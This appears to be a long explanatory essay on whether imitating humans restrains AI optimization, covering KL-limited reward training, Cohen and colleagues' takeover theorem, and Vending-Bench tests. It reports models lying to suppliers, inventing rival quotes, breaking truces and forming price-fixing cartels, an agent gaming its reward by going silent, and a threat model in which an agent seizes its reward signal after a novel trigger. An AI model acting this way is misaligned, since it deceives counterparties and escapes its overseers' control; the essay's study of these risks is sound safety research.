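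One human run is a weak baseline. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models did, which is plausible, but they would need to test more than one person to show it.

### Lies and cartels

By 2026 the models had largely stopped breaking down, and the failures that drew attention involved dishonesty by the models. Andon Labs' second version of the test lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500.

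In a competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 made the most money, $11,182 on average, and paid its customers a total of $8.54 across six runs. It also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

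Human traders have long fixed prices and bluffed about rival offers, and an investigator would recognize everything on this list. In that sense the later models went wrong in a more human way than the earlier ones. Nobody knows whether they did these things more often than human shopkeepers would, because no people ran machines in these contests.

Training for reward badly confounds the case. All these models had been through post-training, and the test's instructions tell them to do whatever it takes to make money. Their behavior also changed quickly between releases. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 deceived others to win, but found no deception by Opus 4.8, which earned less. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor, planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer,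 and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Human writing can hardly have changed that much between releases, so differences in post-training are the more likely cause.

The dishonesty wasn't necessary for success, either. In the competitive test, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7, although it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who had received a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 refunded none. We can therefore learn a good deal from these runs about particular products, but much less about what a pure imitator would do with a shop for a year. A much better test would be to give the same machine to a pretrained model without post-training and compare it with a few dozen people.

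### Copying someone who keeps learning

A person who ran a shop for a year would become a better shopkeeper. Steven Byrnes, the critic who proposed the AlphaZero test, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that an imitator cannot copy this learning. He thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of study but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would carry over to imitating someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

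Byrnes's reasoning depends on which parts of a model can change. When people learn, their brains change, and each change builds on earlier ones. Learning programs do something similar by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a network responds. Suppose an imitator trains on the complete history of such a program as it learns an Atari game over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and ask it to carry on. With its own weights fixed, the imitator has to reproduce the effect of millions of further changes to the learning program's weights. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this by considering every possible program and settling on the right one, but real networks have far fewer options.

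One reply is that a language model can write itself notes, such as where to look for a bug, and these affect everything it does afterwards. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook to consult. He predicts that it would fail to build on the book. To choose each word, the model passes its whole text through a fixed number of layers, and he thinks linear algebra has more concepts that depend on one another than those layers can work through from scratch. In his view, notes wouldn't help, because they would only make the textbook longer. A reader named Alex disagrees, and thinks a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that each new idea became easy to pick up on the next pass.

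Nobody has run the experiment, and the disagreement may be about degree. Byrnes allows that a model can imitate a small number of learning steps from its text alone. Another reader pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out models doing eight-hour programming jobs in unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that somebody who had read two billion lines of code would not need to learn anything for such a job.

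A defender of imitation answered more directly that people learn, so a good enough copy of a person must learn too. On this view, engineers would build a system that can change its own weights and train it, purely by imitation, to change them the way experience changes a person. Byrnes asks what would drive those changes once there was no human left to copy. If it were success at a task, he expects the system to resemble a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, then trains on its score and soon stops being kind.

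Either outcome is a problem for the claim that imitation limits optimization. If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator can't learn as a person does. That makes it safer, but it also gives its owners a strong reason to add a learning mechanism that the safety argument doesn't cover. If the defender is right, the copy does learn as a person does, and it could keep learning for much longer than a human career. After a few centuries, nobody could check its habits against a demonstrator, because no person has ever had that much experience.

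### A million fast copies

Ryan Carey, who worked out when exact imitation has the best guarantee, also named its main drawback, which is that copying human reasoning can basically produce only faster intelligence, not intelligence of a better kind. Even if every copy is perfect, speed and number change the risk, so this limit is less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose people take some catastrophic action once in ten billion decisions and make 100 decisions a day. Over a 40-year career, a given person has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of taking it. A million copies working 100 times as fast make ten billion decisions a day, so on average one of them takes it every day. If the harms happen separately, the copies add only a little over 1% to the total, because eight billion people would already be taking the action 80 times a day.

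Copies of one person don't act independently, however. On news that would make this trader sell nine times out of ten, about 900,000 of the million copies would sell within minutes, whereas a million different traders would disagree. The market could crash even though no copy had done anything unusual for a human. Copying also weakens checks that rely on people refusing to take part. If a fraud needs three accomplices and each candidate would agree 40% of the time, three independent people would all agree about 6% of the time, but three copies of one person looking at the same evidence might all agree nearly 40% of the time. The guarantee for exact imitation covers one copy's actions in situations like those in the record. To cover the group, engineers would need to copy how a million people behave together, which a record of one trader doesn't show.

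Copies that pool their ideas can also optimize much harder than any one copy alone. In the simple model of human choice, the trader thinks of four ideas and takes the best, which is 2 bits of selection. If a million copies think of four ideas each and a manager picks the best of the four million, that is about 22 bits, as much as a quantilizer with q = 1 in 4 million. If one in 40,000 of the trader's ideas is a way to crash the market, the pool contains about 100 of them. One of those will probably win if the manager ranks the pool by expected profit, but they will come last if the copies rank the pool themselves with the scruples of a decent trader.

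Carey's distinction therefore gives less protection than it seems to. A group of copies can search far more thoroughly than people do, even if no copy is cleverer than a person. Imitation still rules out ideas that no human would think of, but it doesn't determine how many ideas the group generates or who chooses among them, and how hard the group optimizes the proxy depends on both.

Speed also makes it harder to keep a copy behaving like the person it imitates. DAgger and Cohen's design both rely on a person to answer when the copy is in an unfamiliar situation. At 100 times human speed, a copy completes an eight-hour working day in under five minutes. If a million such copies each made 10,000 decisions a day and referred just one of them to the trader they were copying, the trader would receive a million questions a day.

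## A language model trained for reward while held close to an imitator

A firm that finds a pure imitator too limited can train it further for reward while limiting how far its behaviour moves from the original, usually with a penalty on KL divergence. Meta's Diplomacy agents planned under a penalty of this kind, and OpenAI used one to train ChatGPT. The hope is that the agent keeps most of the imitator's restraint and becomes only somewhat better at its task.

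In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that holding a reward-trained agent close to an imitator will fail if the agent is capable enough. The limit measures closeness to a model of people, and an agent seeking reward can exploit cases where that model is unsure what people would do. Staying close to what real people would do might well be safe.

### Close to the copy, far from the person

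Training an imitator reduces the divergence from human to imitator, which hardly penalizes small probabilities on things that people never do. The constraint on the agent limits a different divergence, from agent to imitator. The designers want to limit the divergence from agent to human, but that can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

The proof needs only two possible actions. Suppose a trader never stakes the whole account on one trade, but the imitator does so with probability 0.005. The divergence from trader to imitator is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from agent to trader contains the term 0.005 × ln(0.005/0), which is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the trader never does. Making the imitator more accurate doesn't remove the problem. For any positive tolerance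 ε up to 1, if the imitator stakes the whole account with probability ε/2, the divergence from trader to imitator is less than ε, but the divergence from an exact copy of the imitator to the trader is still infinite.

Reward training can then make the mistake more frequent. If staking everything earns a high reward, an agent allowed 0.01 nats of divergence from the imitator can do it 1.8% of the time, up from the imitator's 0.5%. An agent allowed 5.3 nats can do it every time.

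### A plan that begins when something new happens

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideally careful imitator must give forbidden actions some probability in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal predictor like the one in Cohen's reply to Krueger, with every computer program as a hypothesis. Each program's initial weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

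Take a stock index that has never closed above 10,000. The proof goes as follows.

1. Pick any program that predicts the trader. Add an instruction to it: once the index has closed above 10,000, follow a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
2. The addition makes the program D bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^−D times the original's.
3. The two programs make the same predictions until the index passes 10,000. No record from before that day can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
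4. The same addition works for every program. Together, the altered programs hold at least 2^−D of the total weight.
5. When the index does pass 10,000, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−D times the probability that the plan gives it.
6. An agent that now switches to the plan has a divergence from the imitator of at most log2(2^D), which is D bits.

The agent can wait for the new event without using any of its allowance, as long as it matches the imitator in the meantime. If D were 30, by this reasoning a pure imitator would follow the plan about once in a billion times, while an agent allowed 21 nats could follow it every time. The theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's defence of pure imitation because the plan is very improbable for a system that just samples from the imitator, and becomes likely only when something searches for reward.

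The length D includes a description of the event, a description of the reward, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a fixed amount of code for planning. The description of the reward can be very short, such as "add up the reward signal". The plan doesn't need a long description because the program can find it by searching. For an agent acting in the real world, Cohen and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that the only way to secure nearly maximal reward permanently is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. In that case, the theorem applies even if none of the people in the data would ever do this.

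They call the fixed part of D small, but it can still be large compared with the limits used in experiments. Code for a search, the rules of probability and a few conditions could easily take 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A limit of 10 or 20 nats over the agent's whole life would then be far below the amount that the theorem guarantees to be sufficient. But a limit that looks strict for each word can add up to a large total. At 0.001 nats per word, an agent that writes a million words has a total limit of 1,000 nats, and it could use most of that on the switch.

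### Why more data helps so slowly

More records of the trader make the imitator better at predicting ordinary trading, but the amount of data does not appear in the theorem's bound. Data help mainly by ruling out simple events that could serve as a trigger. Once the index has closed above 10,000 during the recorded period, an altered program that switches at 10,000 makes wrong predictions and loses weight. But a program that switches at 20,000 does not lose weight this way, and it is no longer than the program that switches at 10,000.

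Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below the logarithm of the number of steps, the logarithm of that logarithm, and so on. The proof uses a trivial kind of event, the arrival of a particular step number. After a billion steps, most later step numbers take about 30 bits or more to write down, but a few, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, and there is always another round number still to come.

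They also compare the simplest new event of a person's last month with the simplest new event of the second month of life. The later event takes longer to describe, but not much longer given the decades between them. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, because unfamiliar road conditions keep turning up even after enormous amounts of driving.

Neural networks are not Solomonoff inductors, so a real network might generalize from ordinary days to the day the index passes 10,000 and give the takeover plan no more probability than before. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful. That concern seems fair, but it doesn't tell us how large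 D is for any actual model. They therefore tested whether a current model also gives simple, inhuman behaviour enough probability for reward training to find it.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. The experiment capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation at either 10 or 20 nats.

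Most developers instead subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues tried this first but could not find a suitable penalty. Either it became too small to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy, or it was so large that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the limit into the network, which set how much of the remaining divergence budget to use on each token and could not exceed that budget. This is stricter than the usual method, so a badly chosen penalty can't explain the result.

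They ran the experiment three times with a budget of 20 nats and four times with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had earned much less reward than the others. The remaining six runs are good evidence about what an agent does when its training succeeds, but less informative about how often training succeeds.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. A cheerful reply earns more but takes up more of the conversation. If a real exchange takes 50 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 10 tokens, then 250 tokens can hold five real exchanges earning 4.5 in total or 25 silent ones earning 12.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small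 for that change or for making silence certain, but the agent used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

Most of the divergence from the imitator came in the first few replies. After several empty lines, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more of them, just as models that had made mistakes in a running total went on making them. Staying silent then adds almost no divergence. The agent diverges at the start to enter a pattern that the imitator is then likely to continue, which is also how the plan in the theorem works.

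Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on 512-token conversations with the same total divergence budget, which halved the amount allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although the smaller allowance per token might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The researchers advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

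GPT-3.5-turbo also compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%, and it preferred the 10-nat agent's to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. It judged the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 10-nat agent's in 71.0% of pairs and than the 20-nat agent's in 96.0%.

Cohen and colleagues found that an agent can turn an imitator towards a simple and unhelpful pattern with little KL divergence. Nothing dangerous happened, and the experiment tests only part of the argument. In the theorem, the plan is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. The researchers say they have not confirmed that part of the theory.

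### What 10 nats allows

As with the Diplomacy planner, a limit of 10 nats lets the agent do in every conversation what the imitator does in one out of about 22,000 (e^10), and a limit of 20 nats raises that to one out of about 485 million. The 10-nat limit sounds much stricter when expressed as an average over 256 tokens, which is less than 0.04 nats per token.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They didn't search the data, so this is a guess. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people whose text trained the model. But text from the web could include blank worksheets and script templates where the names "Teacher" and "Student" alternate with nothing after them. Mixtral might then be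 predicting its data quite accurately, and the mistake would be to treat those documents as a record of how teachers behave.

A quantilizer with 1/q = 22,000 limits every action separately, while a KL limit that looks equally strict applies only to an average. The table shows the highest probability an agent could give to a single action under each rule.

| How often the imitator takes the action | Quantilizer, 1/q = 22,000 | KL limit of 10 nats |
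|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 76% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0022% | 52% |
| 1 in 10^100 | practically zero | 4.4% |

An agent under the KL limit can behave like the imitator most of the time and use its whole allowance on an occasional action that the imitator would practically never take. The quantilizer can't do this, but the theorem would still apply to it. It caps each probability at 1/q times the imitator's, so if the imitator assigns the takeover plan a probability of 2^−D, a quantilizer that selects among whole policies with q = 2^−D can follow the plan every time. A small allowance would keep the plan rare under either rule, but it would also remove most of the improvement that reward training is meant to bring.

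Some other measures, such as total variation distance, are worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward. With a limit of 0.1, for example, an agent that started as a perfect copy of a person could still, 10% of the time, follow a plan that no person would ever follow. Under a KL limit, anything with zero probability in the starting policy stays at zero.

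### Rewards with very large errors

A perfect copy of people would remove the weakness that Cohen and colleagues exploit, but a KL limit can still fail because of the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, then for any KL limit, however small, policies within it can have arbitrarily high average proxy reward. If only the error is heavy-tailed, such policies can have a true value no better than the starting policy's.

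The agent raises its average reward by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated response. To raise the average by about 10, it can produce responses with an error above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or above a million in 0.001% of cases. The table compares how far each option moves the agent from the imitator when the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e^−t (not heavy-tailed).

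| Error the agent seeks | How often | Cost if the tail is 1/t³ | Cost if the tail is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, seeking a larger error produces the same gain with about 500 times less divergence from the starting policy. With the light tail, the larger error is so much rarer in the starting policy that seeking it no longer reduces the divergence needed.

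"Catastrophic" here means that the true value falls back to its starting level, so the optimization achieves nothing. The agent need not do harm, although a response that exploits an enormous error could be harmful. Kwa and colleagues found the same failure when a system keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold, as a quantilizer does when q shrinks. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but they note that ordinary training might not find them.

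Their tests of real reward models were fairly reassuring. They used one small and one medium-sized open model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the medium-sized model to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though the medium-sized model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with very high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would make the model diverge from the imitator by more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

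A light-tailed reward makes light-tailed errors likely, though not certain. It also doesn't guarantee a good result, because the favourable theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption is false in practice. Earlier experiments found that true reward rises and then falls, which should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent.

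Designers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap suits some tasks poorly. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer losing a million dollars to losing a billion. The Mixtral agent's reward was already capped at 1 per reply, so heavy tails can't explain its silence.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

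As a remedy, Cohen's group proposes changing the imitator and keeping the KL limit. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues had already designed a suitable imitator that asks the human when it is unsure. This pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. The following invented example uses three equally plausible models of a trader.

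| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Sell | 40% | 50% | 40% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Crash the market | 0% | 0% | 20% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Ask the trader | | | | | 20% |

An agent trained for reward could raise the 6.7% probability in the ordinary average, but the limit on divergence prevents it from raising a probability of zero. If the correct model is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. The agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first to 10 nats also limits the second. The agent could still do things the human rarely does, but not things the human would never do.

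This handles the programs that switch to a takeover plan when the index passes 10,000. They may still be in the plausible set, but so is the correct model of the trader, and the method uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator chooses the plausible set by ranking its models by weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. The chance that the correct model ever drops out is at most α divided by its initial weight. If that weight is one in a million, setting α to one in a billion keeps the correct model in the set with at least 99.9% probability. However, the designer has to guess the initial weight, and a smaller α keeps more models in the set, which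 leads to more disagreement and more questions.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rarer over time. They cube the probability of asking at each step and show that the expected sum over infinitely many steps is finite. For the values above and two possible actions, the upper limit on this expected sum is about 5 × 10^34, which is too large to give a useful idea of how long a real person would have to stay available.

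The imitator did much better than this in their small simulation. It worked for a travel agency, choosing restaurant features for three clients who would quit once it became clear that someone was misjudging their tastes. It began with about half a million models of the employee it was copying. Over 32,768 steps it asked her 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The employee followed one of these models exactly, which is the assumption least likely to hold for a real person.

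The bound on questions also covers only an imitator acting alone. An agent trained for reward may choose to enter situations that people rarely enter, where the models' predictions will differ more often. If the agent must stop whenever that happens, its owners have to answer its question or go without the result. They might want an AI to cure malaria by steps that no human researcher would think of, but the imitator is designed to withhold those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and hope for performance that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

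Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for language. One could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but models trained on similar data may all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

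### Whether developers still limit divergence

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as trained for reward under a KL limit. That description no longer fits how developers train models to reason, because many developers have weakened or dropped the limit for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The limit remains standard in training on human preferences, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes it in the basic method for that training.

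*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains that a learned reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was trained on, so the policy has to stay near them. A program that checks a sum does not have this limit. Developers also want reasoning models to find methods that the original model rarely uses, and a penalty for leaving the original model discourages this. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty to zero for that reason.

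A survey of early open reasoning models, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists five projects that left the penalty out and two that kept it, with good results in both groups. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test on another model, in which even a penalty with a weight of 0.001 pulled the model back almost to its reference version during the second stage of training. The survey adds that the model's scores on competition mathematics stopped improving much, and the developers dropped the penalty. By the end of the year, *Olmo 3* (2025) described leaving it out as common practice and reported that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training.

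Keeping a model close to the reference model does not always do as much harm as the Skywork result suggests. In *APO* (2025), models that handle both images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but their reasoning later deteriorated and they did worse on general tests. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) left the penalty out of its main experiments, but when the researchers added KL terms in a small medical test, the model still learned what its teacher supplied.

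*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, kept the KL term but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training. This makes the limit much weaker over a long run. If training makes a one-in-a-million action ten times as likely between replacements, the action becomes certain after six rounds. The KL divergence within each round is at most 2.3 nats, but the total change measured from the original model is 13.8 nats. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects benefit from penalties of different strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

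For its V4 models, DeepSeek first trains separate specialists, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trains a single model to reproduce their abilities. The last step is again imitation, but of models trained for reward rather than people. A KL limit around those specialists would keep a new agent close to what they learned from reward, including any tricks for earning it that no person would have used.

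Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose much less about how they train their strongest models, so it is unclear whether they have made the same change. Where a developer has dropped the limit, starting from an imitator of humans still influences what the agent tries first, but the training objective no longer penalizes the agent for moving away from that imitator. Any restraint then has to come from the reward, and a program that checks only the final answer does not penalize an agent for how it got there.
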